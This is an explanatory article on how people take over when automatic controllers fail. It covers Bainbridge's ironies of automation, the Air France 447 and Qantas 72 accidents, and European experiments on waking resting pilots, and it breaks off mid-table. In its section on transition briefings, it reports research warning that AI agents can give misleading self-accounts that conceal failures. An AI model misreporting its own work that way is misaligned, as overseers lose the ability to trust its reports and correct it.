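# When an automatic controller fails in an emergency: whether to ask the crew to take over

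## What taking over from a failed controller involves

An automatic controller is any machine that runs a process without moment-to-moment human input. Examples include autopilots, the computers that run chemical plants, the driving systems of robotaxis, and AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Designers usually keep a person available to handle whatever the machine cannot. A takeover is the transfer of control from the machine to that person.

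The person trained to take over is often not ready when the controller fails. On a long flight, a night shift or a weekend, they may be asleep or at home, and the people near the controller know less. Somebody then has to decide whether to leave the process in a condition it can stay in for a while, act at once on what the people present know, or wake or call the trained person and wait. Sometimes whoever is there makes that decision, but often the organisation made it years earlier, when it wrote the rota and the emergency procedure.

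A successful takeover depends heavily on two durations. The time available runs from the failure until nobody can prevent the harm. The time to readiness runs from the call until the trained person can act reliably, including waking, travel, access and briefing. If the time to readiness is longer, the call cannot help, however good the person is, unless someone on the spot extends the time available.

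### How controllers fail

A controller can disengage, act wrongly while still engaged, or stop and signal for help. Someone can also switch it off. The person who takes over has a different job in each case.

When a controller disengages, usually with an alarm, it leaves the process to whoever is there. The process keeps moving, so the person has to control it first and diagnose the failure later. The failure is at least obvious, which is how Bainbridge (1983) wanted machines to fail. Her paper, *Ironies of Automation*, is the starting point for much later work on takeovers. Engineers of the time counted "graceful degradation", a gradual loss of performance, among the advantages of people over machines. She advised against building it into computers because a person watching for a failure can easily miss a slow decline.

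A controller that acts wrongly while engaged is harder to deal with. The person must notice the fault, stop trusting the controller and work out how to override it before taking over. Bainbridge pointed out that a controller can hide a fault by correcting for its effects, so that nobody notices the drift until it has gone too far. In *Framing Automation and Human Error*, van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) explain that automation can also work against its users while doing what it was programmed to do, because designers sometimes fail to foresee the situation in which it will run. They also mention phantom braking, in which a car brakes for no good reason and the driver, who is supposed to step in, has no quick way to override it. According to *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), the main task of human-factors specialists is therefore to specify how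 the display shows what the automation is doing, including when it performs as designed and a safety event still follows.

When a controller stops and asks for help, its supervisor goes from being "on the loop" to being "in the loop", as Baum and Laux (2026) define these terms in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. A person is in the loop if the decision process cannot produce an output without them, and on the loop if the process produces outputs by default but the person can prevent, change or override them. Baum and Laux compare the person in the loop to a gate, as when a computer acts only after a human approves, and the person on the loop to a switch, as when a computer gives the human a limited time to veto. Once the controller has stopped, the supervisor has to give a good answer to a particular question, and may not have been following what led up to it.

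An AI agent that pauses before deleting files can usually wait until morning for an answer, but a car on a motorway cannot. SAE International's *Automated driving*, a summary from the engineering body that defined the industry's levels of automation, describes a "request to intervene" as a notification that the driver should promptly begin or resume driving. The person who receives it is the "fallback-ready user". Connected Automated Driving's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), a glossary entry that draws on SAE's standard, requires this user to be qualified, able to operate the vehicle, and receptive to requests and to evident failures, which excludes a qualified driver who is asleep.

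People also switch off working controllers because they distrust them, misread them, or prefer to do the job themselves. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. Someone who switches a controller off chooses when to take over, but must then do everything the controller was doing, including functions that nobody in the room had thought about. Colleagues also need to know that a person has taken over. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, places failures within a system of several people and several machines. That view suits this case because the person who switches the controller off is not always the one who has to run the process afterwards.

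Researchers more often sort failures by cause. Van Paassen and colleagues distinguish between basic failures, such as a broken sensor; design-induced failures; poor coordination between machine and operator; and systemic failures, in which several automated functions compete for one person's attention or interfere with each other. Sorting by cause helps a designer more than it helps the person at the controls, because the same broken sensor can make one controller disengage and another act on false data, and what the person should do first differs between the two.

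### What people can do about it

Suppose a lift stops between floors in a block of flats at two in the morning with one passenger inside. The night porter is in the lobby, and the lift technician is asleep at home.

The porter can leave the lift where it is. Its brake holds it in place, so the lift is already in a safe state, one it can hold with little risk while people work out what to do. Engineers of automated cars call the equivalent a minimal risk condition. BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, defines it as a stable, stopped condition and adds that its form depends on the vehicle and the fault. A car with a minor sensor fault on a motorway might pull onto the hard shoulder and switch on its hazard lights, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar, its laser range sensor, might halt where it is. UN News' *New global rules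 clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026. During drafting, the requirements specified when a vehicle needs a minimal risk condition but not how it gets there, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation. Possible end points ranged from the traffic lane to the nearest parking spot.

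Some processes have no safe state within reach. Bainbridge thought automatic shutdown the obvious answer where it is simple and cheap, but an aircraft in the air has to be stabilised instead. Whether a machine can reach a safe state can also change from minute to minute. Cars at SAE's Level 3 drive themselves under set conditions and need a person to take over. Connected Automated Driving's *Dynamic driving task fallback* notes that some of these cars can stop safely by themselves when the road has a clear shoulder, but not when it has none.

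The porter can also restart the lift. A restart is quick and needs little skill, and it works if the cause of the fault has passed. If the cause is still there, the fault comes back, and the restart may have wiped the record the technician would have used to find the cause. Restarting a machine while the process it controls is in motion also raises the question of who controls that process while the machine boots.

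Or the porter can improvise, that is, act at once with the people and means at hand, without the trained specialist or a procedure written for the fault. He might force the doors and try to pull the passenger out, which could end with one of them in the shaft. Improvising differs from a drilled emergency response, which Bainbridge recommended for "buying time" when a failure is not too fast, provided that operators practise it often on a realistic simulator and the designers have covered every category of failure. Drilled responses will never cover every failure, so operators have to improvise for the rest. Bainbridge found it odd to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence in situations the instructions leave out.

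The remaining option is to wake or call trained people. They have the most skill, but they arrive late. Those who were asleep have sleep inertia, a temporary impairment of thinking and performance just after waking. All of them are also out of the loop, meaning they lack a current picture of the process because they have not been controlling or following it.

The porter should probably combine these responses. He can ring the technician, leave the car on its brake, talk to the passenger through the doors, and ask the technician over the phone whether a restart is safe. It is better to ring early, because the technician starts getting ready only after the call. If the call proves unnecessary, the technician loses some sleep, but if the porter first tries three restarts and they all fail, that time is lost. Holding a safe state goes well with calling because it preserves the situation for the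 expert, whereas improvising can make it worse.

Some failures leave no time for a person to take over. Bainbridge wrote that if harm follows within a few seconds and without warning, a reliable automatic response is necessary whatever it costs. She added that if engineers cannot supply one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. In other cases, there is nothing useful for a person to take over. Van Paassen and colleagues give the example of the computer that keeps a jet engine within its operating limits, which is so reliable that direct manual control by the pilots could not meaningfully improve safety.

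### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge was a psychologist at University College London. Her paper was only a few pages long and dealt mainly with process plants, with some examples from flight decks. In a 2017 tribute also titled *Ironies of Automation*, Strauch counted 1,800 scholarly works citing her paper by late 2016. Bainbridge used "irony" to mean a result directly opposite to the one people expected.

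A designer regards the human operator as unreliable and automates as much of the job as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary mix, and since the routine work has gone, they tend to be rare and difficult. The operator has to watch the machine and, when it goes wrong, either take over or call someone more experienced.

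Automation also takes away the practice that these tasks need. An experienced operator can change a plant's output smoothly with few moves, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. Manual skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may control the plant like a beginner. Such an operator also has trouble telling whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own last move. Knowledge fades too, because people quickly recall what they use often and develop a working understanding of a process only by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

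The operator also needs to know the current state of the process. An operator in manual control keeps in mind predictions and half-made decisions about what the plant will do next, and these take time to develop. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who must act immediately can't do this and has to decide on very little information.

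Bainbridge thought the operator could not avoid these problems by watching closely. She cited vigilance experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Alarms are therefore needed, and somebody has to notice when they fail. Asking the operator to keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. A deeper difficulty is that the company installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, but now asks the operator to judge whether the computer is doing the job properly.

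When a person has to take over, something is wrong with the process, so they need more skill than usual and less work. Automation has left them with less skill and more work. Bainbridge added that a supervisor called in to help will not be able to take over either if he has not been reviewing what he knows of the process or practising the manual skills it needs.

Later evidence supports the part about monitoring fairly well. Strauch cites an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people controlling a system by hand detected its failures better than people monitoring automation. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes research in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people doing the task manually. Bainbridge recommended a short spell of hands-on control in every shift or, failing that, simulator practice. She admitted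 that no simulator can present a fault nobody has thought of, and concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may need the most spending on training. She also granted that the argument is weaker for a controller that needs intervention every day, because its operators stay in practice.

Whether this carries over to AI agents is less settled. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that it does, and that long use of agents wears down the abilities needed to oversee them. But the person overseeing an agent is usually busy. Agents produce plans, tool calls and text faster than anyone can review them, and they keep asking for permission, until users suffer from "approval fatigue" and stop looking closely at what they approve. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) similarly argues that a user can keep prompting and approving while paying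 only superficial attention to the details that need judgement. So an agent's overseer may be out of the loop even while constantly approving its actions. This differs somewhat from the condition Bainbridge described, but it leaves the person about as badly prepared to take over.

### The parts of time to readiness

People can easily underestimate the time to readiness because they tend to think only of the journey. In the lift example, with invented but ordinary figures, the technician's phone might ring on and off for four minutes before he notices it. He needs ten minutes to wake up and dress, and twenty-five to drive over. The porter takes five minutes to find the key to the machine room. The technician then spends ten minutes reading the fault log and checking where the lift car is, and another five moving it a little to check that it responds as he expects. The total is 59 minutes,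 and the drive takes less than half of that.

A technician who slept in the building would avoid the drive but would still have to do everything else involved in taking over. A pilot resting a few metres from the cockpit is in roughly the same position. Remote access also removes the journey, though a forgotten password may replace the key as an obstacle.

People most often leave out the steps of noticing and understanding the fault. Lecture slides on NASA's training site attribute the poor response of out-of-the-loop people to failing to notice that something is wrong or failing to understand what it is. A loud enough alarm can make people notice, but the time they need to understand the fault is hard to shorten. Bainbridge's figure of 15 to 30 minutes was for rested people joining a process that was running normally, and someone who has just woken up to a fault should not expect to need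 less.

A transition briefing can help by giving a returning crew member the current state of the system before he or she acts. It only works if somebody present knows that state, and after hours of smooth automatic running perhaps nobody does. Another possible source is an AI system's self-explanation, its own account of why it acted or failed. This is immediately available and easy to request, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that agents can give misleading accounts of their own behaviour, including reports that conceal failures. A briefing based on such an account could lead the crew member to take the wrong action.

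The total should also include the final minutes, when the technician moves the car slightly and watches. Bainbridge noted that out-of-practice operators may have to wait for feedback after each move because they can no longer predict the result, and they wait longer when the process reacts slowly.

Being stuck in a lift for 59 minutes is a nuisance for a healthy passenger, but one with chest pains may have only ten minutes. In that case, the porter should ring the emergency services first instead of waiting for the technician. They know less about this lift than the technician does, but they are awake and have the tools to open it.

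## Air France 447 and Qantas 72: pilots who took over without an explanation

On two long flights, the autopilot of an Airbus A330 disconnected in cruise while one of the three pilots was on a rest break. On Qantas flight 72, from Singapore to Perth on 7 October 2008, the first officer had just left the cockpit and the captain was flying. On Air France flight 447, from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, the captain had left and two co-pilots were flying. Both crews took over within seconds, saw messages that did not explain the fault, and called their colleague back. The Qantas aircraft landed 52 minutes later with more than a hundred people injured. The Air France aircraft hit the sea on 1 June 2009, four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

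Investigators reconstructed both flights almost second by second. BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) is the French investigators' account of Air France 447, based largely on data from recorders that a search team raised from the Atlantic seabed in May 2011. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) summarises the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's findings on Qantas 72.

### Air France 447

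Air France had added a third pilot so that the crew could take turns resting on the long flight. Shortly before 2:00 UTC the captain woke the co-pilot who was resting, and that pilot took the captain's left-hand seat. The co-pilot on the right, who was flying, told him about the turbulence ahead and the air temperature that kept them from climbing. The captain listened to this briefing and left the cockpit at 2:01:58. His formal stand-in was the pilot on the right, who had 807 flying hours on this type of aircraft, compared with 4,479 for the pilot on the left and 1,747 for the captain.

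An airliner calculates its speed from air pressure, measured partly by three Pitot probes, which are heated tubes that face the oncoming air. In some clouds, ice crystals collect inside a probe faster than its heater can clear them. The measured pressure then falls, and so does the calculated speed, although the aircraft has not slowed. According to BEA, such a blockage generally clears after one or two minutes.

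It is likely that at 2:10:05 the speed measurements stopped agreeing, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight control computers changed from "normal law" to "alternate law". These laws are sets of rules for turning a pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. In normal law the computers limit the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, so the aircraft cannot stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. Alternate law has no such limit, so the wing loses lift if the pilot raises the nose too far. In cruise, only about 1.5 degrees separated the normal angle of attack from the one that sets off the stall warning.

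| Time (UTC) | Since disconnection | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | 0:00 | The autopilot disconnects, then the automatic thrust. The pilot on the right takes the controls and raises the nose. |
| 2:10:16 | 0:11 | The pilot on the left says that they have lost the speeds. The aircraft is climbing. |
| 2:10:36 | 0:31 | The left-hand speed display recovers. It shows 223 knots, about 50 fewer than before the climb. |
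| 2:10:50 | 0:45 | The pilot on the left starts calling the captain. |
| 2:10:51 | 0:46 | The stall warning begins to sound continuously. The flying pilot selects full thrust and raises the nose again. |
| About 2:11:06 | 1:01 | All three speed displays agree, at 185 knots. The climb ends at about 38,000 feet. |
| 2:11:37 | 1:32 | The pilot on the left takes control. The pilot on the right takes it back almost at once. |
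| 2:11:42 | 1:37 | The captain enters. Within seconds the speeds become invalid and the stall warning stops. |
| 2:12:02 | 1:57 | Both co-pilots say that they have no valid displays. |
| About 2:12:17 | 2:12 | The flying pilot lowers the nose. The speeds return, and so does the stall warning. |
| 2:13:32 | 3:27 | The flying pilot says that they are about to reach 10,000 feet. |
| 2:14:17 | 4:12 | The ground proximity warning sounds. |
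| 2:14:28 | 4:23 | The recordings end at impact. |

The crew nearly regained control for a moment. The pilot on the left noticed the climb and several times asked his colleague, who was flying, to descend. The flying pilot lowered the nose, and by 2:10:49 it was only a little above 6 degrees, with the roll under control and the angle of attack just below 5 degrees. Two seconds later the continuous stall warning began, and he pulled the nose up again. Over the next minute the horizontal stabiliser, the large adjustable surface at the tail, moved from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up, where it stayed until the end of the flight.

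The captain came in 52 seconds after the first call, with two minutes and 46 seconds left before the crash. The aircraft was at about 35,000 feet, falling at roughly 10,000 feet a minute and rolling as far as 40 degrees to the right. The nose pointed up, by as much as 15 degrees, and the engines were close to full power. A pilot who did not know the altitude and rate of descent could mistake that for a climb. The angle of attack, which was above 40 degrees, would have settled the matter, but the A330 did not display it to pilots. The captain would have heard the stall warning for about three seconds before it stopped. He got very little briefing. He had missed the climb, the loss of speed and the nose-up inputs that caused them, and twenty seconds after he arrived his colleagues were telling him that they had no valid displays.

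### The procedure for unreliable airspeed

Airbus had a procedure for this fault. In steady flight, an aircraft's attitude and thrust determine its speed, so a pilot who sets both to known values gets a safe speed without having to read it. When BEA checked whether earlier crews had followed the procedure, it looked for three actions: switching off the flight directors (crossbars on the main display that show the pilot where to steer), disconnecting the automatic thrust and setting the recommended value by hand, and holding the nose 5 degrees up. Steady flight at a known attitude and thrust is probably the closest an airborne aircraft can get to a safe state. Pilots can reach it with very little diagnosis, because they only have to realise that the displayed speeds are wrong.

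The co-pilots realised within eleven seconds that they had lost the airspeed readings, but BEA concluded that they never connected this with the procedure for it. All three pilots had done a simulator exercise on doubtful airspeed during the 2008–09 training season.

The messages on the central screen did little to help the pilots make the connection. For most faults on an A330, this screen shows a message with the required actions listed beneath it. But ATSB, describing the same family of aircraft, gives unreliable airspeed as an example of a situation with no such message, in which pilots must start the procedure from memory. A disconnection like this one produces messages that the autopilot is off, the automatic thrust is off and the thrust is locked. These are consequences of the iced probes, and pilots have to work out the cause themselves. The pilot on the left read the messages aloud,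 in what BEA called a disorganised manner, and mentioned the loss of automatic thrust and the change of control law.

BEA studied 13 earlier cases, from five airlines, in which an A330 or the related A340 lost reliable airspeed in cruise. It found no sign that any of these crews had applied the procedure either, and four did not identify the problem as unreliable airspeed. Yet all 13 aircraft stayed within their safe range of speeds and angles. The crews held roughly the cruising attitude or descended to gain some margin, and all of them eventually got the autopilot back.

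Air France 447 therefore seems to have crashed only partly because the crew forgot the procedure. Following it would very probably have saved them, but other crews who left it out survived as long as they did not climb steeply. BEA also simulated the first 50 seconds without the flying pilot's inputs, and found that the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left with little change in pitch or altitude. A pilot who had only kept the wings level would probably have had valid speeds again within about a minute. The evidence from the 13 cases is limited, because BEA could study only flights with usable records and left out several other known events.

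According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, Airbus and Air France had recognised deficiencies in the probes, and modifications to the aircraft began on 30 May 2009, two days before the accident. The European regulator had analysed earlier icing events and decided not to make new probes mandatory.

### Why the pilot may have kept pulling

Startle is an involuntary reaction to something sudden, in which muscles tense and attention narrows. The flying pilot's actions in the first seconds after the autopilot disconnected fit this well. He moved the stick from side to side almost as far as it would go, and within about ten seconds he had raised the nose to 11 degrees.

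He was not the first A330 pilot to react like this. On a flight by the Brazilian airline TAM in November 2003, at least two probes iced up and both pilots mistakenly raised the nose when the autopilot disengaged, one of them by pulling the stick to its stop. The stall warning sounded several times, and each time the crew responded correctly by pushing the nose down hard. The forces on board ranged from almost twice normal gravity to slightly below zero, but the altitude varied by less than 600 feet during the four-minute episode.

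Startle explains the first pull on Air France 447 better than the later ones, which went on for minutes. Some of the displays may have encouraged the later pulls. When a probe ices up, the displayed altitude also drops, by 300 to 350 feet on the two main systems, which gives a pilot a reason to climb a little. The flight directors, which the crew had left on, disappeared and came back several times. They showed the steering for a climb of 6,000 feet a minute for ten seconds from 2:10:26, and for a climb of 1,400 from 2:10:47 until just before the captain came in. The arrow on the speed scale, which predicts the speed ten seconds ahead, may also have shown a significant acceleration around the time the stall warning began, according to BEA, because the computer registers the sudden recovery of a speed reading as acceleration. BEA points out that pilots learn to regard excessive speed as a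 serious danger, and raising the nose is a natural way to slow down. The recorders captured the pilot's stick inputs but not which display he was looking at, so these are only plausible explanations.

The stall warning should have overridden all of this. AVweb notes that the pilots never mentioned it, although it sounded continuously for 54 seconds. It was less convincing at first, sounding twice in the first ten seconds, for 0.9 and 0.4 seconds. BEA calculated that the second of these warnings should have lasted until about 2:10:15.5 and that a third should have followed. The warning threshold depends partly on measured speed. The iced probes that caused the autopilot to disconnect probably also raised this threshold above the real angle of attack, which cut the early warnings short.

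Later the stall warning became misleading. It relied on angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes that need enough airflow to give a reliable reading. To prevent false alarms, the designers had the computers treat the readings as invalid when all three measured speeds fell below 60 knots. Air France 447 was falling so steeply, with its nose up, that the measured speeds dropped below this limit, and the warning stopped while the aircraft was deep in a stall. When the flying pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speeds became valid and the warning sounded again, so a pilot who judged his actions by the warning would have thought that lowering the nose was a mistake. The warning came back ten times after 2:11:45, and BEA found a matching nose-up input on two of those occasions.

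### Qantas 72

The first officer of Qantas 72 left for his rest break at 04:39 UTC, early afternoon in Western Australia. The captain was flying, and the second officer, a relief pilot, had moved into the right-hand seat. The sky was clear and the air was smooth.

The A330 has three identical units that calculate speed, altitude, angle of attack and attitude and send them to the other systems. At 04:40:26 the first unit began to send out "spikes", which are brief, grossly incorrect values. Many occurred because the unit labelled the value of one measurement as another, so the flight control computers could receive a different measurement as an angle of attack. The first false angle recorded was 50.6 degrees, whereas the aircraft cruises at 2 or 3 degrees. The unit marked most of its false air data as valid.

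The autopilot disconnected two seconds after the spikes began, and the captain took over by hand. During the next two minutes the voice recorder picked up at least 22 caution chimes, ten stall warnings and seven overspeed warnings. The speed and altitude on the captain's display were jumping about, but they were steady on the first officer's display and the standby instruments, so he flew by those. He tried the second autopilot for about 15 seconds and then disconnected it. ATSB found that none of the messages on the screen required urgent action or suggested a problem with the flight controls, but the captain was still not satisfied with them. Flight Safety Australia's *Beast in the machine* describes Captain Sullivan as uneasy about the continuing alarms when he called for First Officer Peter Lipsett.

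The second officer was on the cabin phone passing on that request when the aircraft suddenly dived, at 04:42:27. The flight control computers had moved the elevators at the tail, as they would to prevent a stall. They normally averaged the angles of attack from the first two units. If either angle differed too much from those of the other two units, the computers ignored it and used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. This worked well for a single spike. But if a second spike arrived just as the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers could accept the false angle as real.

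The captain pulled back on the stick at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. The nose went down to 8.4 degrees below the horizon, and people not wearing seat belts hit the ceiling. The aircraft dropped 690 feet before he recovered. At 04:45:08 the nose pitched down again, and the captain's input again had no effect for at least two seconds. This time the nose went down to 3.5 degrees below the horizon and the aircraft lost 400 feet.

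The two dives injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. Twelve people had serious injuries, and another 39 received hospital treatment. At least 60 passengers were seated with their belts unfastened. They and the people who were standing were hurt much worse than the rest.

After the second dive the computers went into alternate law, which lacks the high angle of attack protection that lowers the nose to prevent a stall. But the crew could not be sure that the danger was over and prepared for more dives. They thought the computers had gone into the most basic control law, because the automatic trim had stopped working. The captain trimmed the aircraft by hand, disconnected the automatic thrust and flew on the standby instruments for the rest of the flight.

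The pilots tried to work through the messages, but new ones kept appearing at the top of the list and pushing the others down. Repeated stall and overspeed warnings, which they could not silence, distracted them further. They eventually decided that the screen was no use, and at 04:56 the first officer phoned the airline's maintenance centre in Sydney by satellite. The engineers there could see the fault messages and noticed that they all involved the first unit, but could not yet recommend an action. They later suggested switching off one of the flight control computers, which made no difference to the warnings. A message that included switching off the air-data part of the faulty unit in its list of actions first appeared at 05:13, more than half an hour after the fault began. The ATSB could not determine how long it stayed on the screen. The captain descended cautiously in wide turns and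 landed at Learmonth, the nearest suitable airport, at 05:32.

The ATSB found how the false angles got past the flight control computers, but it never established why the unit produced them. It considered a software bug, corrupted software, a hardware fault, temperature or vibration, and electromagnetic interference, including from a naval communication station near Learmonth, and found each unlikely. A high-energy particle from the atmosphere may have struck a chip in the unit, but there was not enough evidence to tell. The unit worked normally after its power was switched off and on again. It had behaved similarly in September 2006, and a different unit did so in December 2008, but neither aircraft dived. These and the Qantas 72 failure are the only known cases in more than 128 million hours of operation.

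Airbus could still fix the flaw it did understand. ATSB describes new software that checks each angle of attack for inconsistency or oscillation and rejects a suspect source for the rest of the flight. This also stops false stall warnings based on that source. The European regulator certified the software in 2011 for all but one of the A330 and A340 models.

### Comparing the two takeovers

On Air France 447, the automatic controller disconnected, but the flight control computers kept carrying out the pilot's stick movements, and those movements stalled the aircraft. On Qantas 72, the autopilot also disconnected, but the more dangerous fault was in computers that remained between the stick and the tail. The captain had already taken over when the first dive began, but this made no difference for two seconds, because a person can take over only from the parts of a machine that its designers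 allow people to bypass.

The captain flying the Qantas aircraft had 13,592 flying hours, and the co-pilot flying the Air France one had 2,936. The captain's experience may well have helped, and ATSB judged the Qantas crew's response timely and appropriate. But the Qantas captain also had clear weather, daylight and two sources of speed data that never failed, while the Air France co-pilots were in cloud at night, and at times all three of their probes were iced up. The two accidents differ in too many ways to show how much of the difference in outcome was due to experience.

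The Qantas crew had nearly two minutes between the autopilot disconnection and the first dive, but they could not have used that time to prevent the dive because they had no indication that one was possible. After recovering from the second dive, they flew for about another 47 minutes in an aircraft that mostly responded normally. The Air France 447 pilots had only 46 seconds between the disconnection and the continuous stall warning, and they spent some of that time reading messages that did not help.

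Both crews heard stall warnings, which were false on Qantas 72 and genuine on Air France 447. The Qantas pilots had good grounds to doubt theirs, because the warnings kept cutting out before completing a cycle, they were mixed with overspeed warnings, and two sets of instruments showed normal flight. But a pilot could not safely dismiss a stall warning just because it was short, since the first two on Air France 447 were real and each lasted less than a second. The later warning on Air France 447 was continuous and came with a vibration that was probably the shaking of an aircraft close to a stall. The ATSB reviewed 245 stall warnings and warning-system events reported over five years and found that about 70 per cent of the warnings were genuine, and that system faults caused false warnings in only a minority of cases. Crews should therefore start by believing a stall warning, and need strong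 evidence from other instruments before they ignore it.

### Would an earlier call to the captain have saved Air France 447?

If the pilot on the left had called the captain as soon as the autopilot disconnected, and the captain had again taken 52 seconds to arrive, he would have entered the cockpit at 2:10:57, six seconds after the continuous stall warning began. BEA estimates that by then the angle of attack had reached about 10 degrees and the aircraft was shaking hard enough to deter a test pilot from going further. Even an immediate call would therefore have brought the captain back too late to prevent the approach to the stall, and he would still have needed time to understand what was happening.

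He might still have helped the others recover. A more realistic early call, made when the pilot on the left said that they had lost the speeds, would have brought the captain in at about 2:11:08, when the aircraft was close to the top of its climb. For the next half a minute or so, the stall warning was sounding and all three speed displays agreed on a dangerously low value. This was far better evidence than he found at 2:11:42, when the warning was about to stop and the speeds were about to disappear. He could have told the flying pilot to lower the nose, with an authority that the pilot on the left lacked.

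The investigation does not establish whether this would have worked. BEA's simulation runs only to 2:10:54, because its model of the aircraft is not valid outside the conditions that Airbus had explored in test flights, so it cannot show how late the crew could have lowered the nose and still recovered. The captain was not clearly better prepared for this fault than the co-pilots. His recent training on doubtful airspeed was the same kind of simulator exercise that they had done, and the colleague who called him had more hours on the A330 and A340. The captain had been out of the cockpit for only eight minutes when the autopilot disconnected, so he may not have been asleep. A captain woken from deep sleep would also have had to cope with sleep inertia.

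The call also occupied the pilot on the left, who signalled the rest compartment five times between 2:11:10 and 2:11:27 while the stall warning was sounding. He was the only person in the cockpit free to check the instruments, and he had already noticed the climb. He might have done more good by naming the stall, or by keeping the controls when he took them ten seconds later.

Qantas 72 shows how long it can take to get a colleague back to the cockpit, even one who is awake and nearby. The first officer had been gone for about three minutes when the second officer tried to call him back. The first dive interrupted the request, and the second officer repeated it after the second dive. The first officer returned at 04:47:40, more than five minutes after the first attempt, when the captain had already recovered from both dives. He reported injuries in the cabin, which supported the decision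 to divert, and then took over the radio calls. The crew had time for this useful work because the aircraft was already flying steadily.

In BEA's list of the events that led to the Air France accident, every item after the icing concerns what the crew did or failed to recognise in the cockpit: the control inputs that destabilised the aircraft, the procedure they did not connect with the lost speeds, and the stall they did not identify. The list does not include a late call to the captain. BEA did make recommendations about how a captain hands over to a relief, which bear on whether the captain could have delayed his break until the aircraft was through the bad weather. He would then have been in the cockpit when the speed readings failed, so there would have been no delay in calling him back. But he would have been just as exposed to the surprise and the confusing displays as the co-pilots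 were.

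## Waking a resting pilot: the European experiments

Air France 447 carried three pilots so that one could rest while the other two stayed at the controls. Under extended minimum crew operations (eMCO), a long-haul flight would carry only two pilots. They would fly the take-off, climb, approach and landing together, and during the cruise one would fly alone while the other slept. The pilot flying would wake the other for anything he or she could not handle alone.

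Aircraft manufacturers took this idea to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), whose rules require at least two pilots on a jet airliner. EASA commissioned a research project, led by the Dutch and German aerospace centres NLR and DLR, to find out whether eMCO could be as safe as keeping two pilots in the cockpit throughout the flight. The researchers reviewed the literature, surveyed pilots and ran two experiments. In an A320 simulator, pilots slept in the cockpit and had to deal with an engine fire soon after waking. In an A350 simulator, nobody slept, but the crews faced harder decisions. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Zon and Roelen, June 2025) brings the findings together.

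### The dispute over flying with fewer pilots

The manufacturers argue that existing cockpit automation allows one pilot to look after long stretches of cruise. *Aeromedical concerns about extended minimum crew operations* (Simons, Maher and colleagues, 2025) gives two arguments for eMCO: lower costs, and longer sleep on board, which would make longer flights possible. *Report on pilot fatigue and human performance* (Van Drongelen, Marsman and colleagues, 2024) adds a possible worldwide pilot shortage. Help from the ground, cockpits that reduce workload and a system that detects an incapacitated pilot are meant to make up for the absence of the resting pilot. But Zon and Roelen could not judge how well the systems for detecting incapacitation or supporting briefings between the pilots would work, because the manufacturers did not give the researchers details of them.

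Zon and Roelen also doubted that eMCO would save airlines money. Assuming that the legal limits on pilots' duty time would not change, they expected eMCO to leave most of an airline's costs unchanged while adding the cost of new systems and training. Airlines might gain if the rules allowed longer duty periods for eMCO flights, but Zon and Roelen found no indication that anyone planned this.

Pilots' unions oppose eMCO. The North American union ALPA hosts Simons and colleagues' article on its website. Juan Carlos Lozano of IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, raised the issue of crew experience at a workshop in February 2024 (Ferraiuolo, 2024, *Second Stakeholder Engagement Workshop Minutes of the Meeting*). Nobody expected eMCO to change the licensing rules, so the crew could consist of a captain and a first officer with the minimum experience. He asked the researchers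 to treat that as the worst case, and they said they would try. Neither experiment tested such a crew, because captains did all the solo flying in the A320 experiment and the least experienced solo pilot in the A350 experiment had 3,200 flying hours.

At the same workshop, Ney Ricardo Moscati of the Brazilian manufacturer Embraer also raised doubts, pointing out that pilots might find it hard to sleep on command. If so, one pilot would be alone at the controls while the other got little extra rest.

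### An engine fire four minutes after waking

*Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia”* (Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier, 2025) describes the A320 experiment at DLR's simulator centre in Braunschweig. Five crews, each with a captain and a first officer, arrived at three in the morning after an average of 3.6 hours' sleep and started flying at six, already at cruise. Half an hour later the first officer put on a sleeping mask and earplugs and tried to sleep in his reclined seat while the captain flew alone.

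Three of the crews had their rest cut short. After 67 minutes, a researcher playing the air traffic controller announced that the destination airport had closed. The eMCO procedure then required the captain to wake the first officer. If he had not done so within a minute, the experimenters told him to. Three minutes after the announcement, an engine caught fire. The researchers scheduled the fire after the wake-up call because the captain might otherwise have dealt with it alone while the first officer was still waking up.

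The other two crews had their full rest. The captain woke the first officer after 130 minutes, who then waited another 20 minutes before resuming his duties. The same announcement and fire came about 40 minutes after that, when his sleep inertia should have worn off.

Electrodes on the side of the face recorded how the first officers slept. The equipment failed on one of the three crews with a shortened rest, so that group's averages come from only two people. On average, they had slept for 38 minutes and been awake for 3.9 minutes when the fire began. The announcement came only three minutes before the fire, so both seem to have woken shortly before anyone had a reason to wake them, unless the timetable slipped by a minute. They also woke from the lightest stage of sleep, which probably reduced their sleep inertia.

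| Average time from the start of the fire | Rest cut short (3 crews) | Full rest (2 crews) |
|---|---|---|
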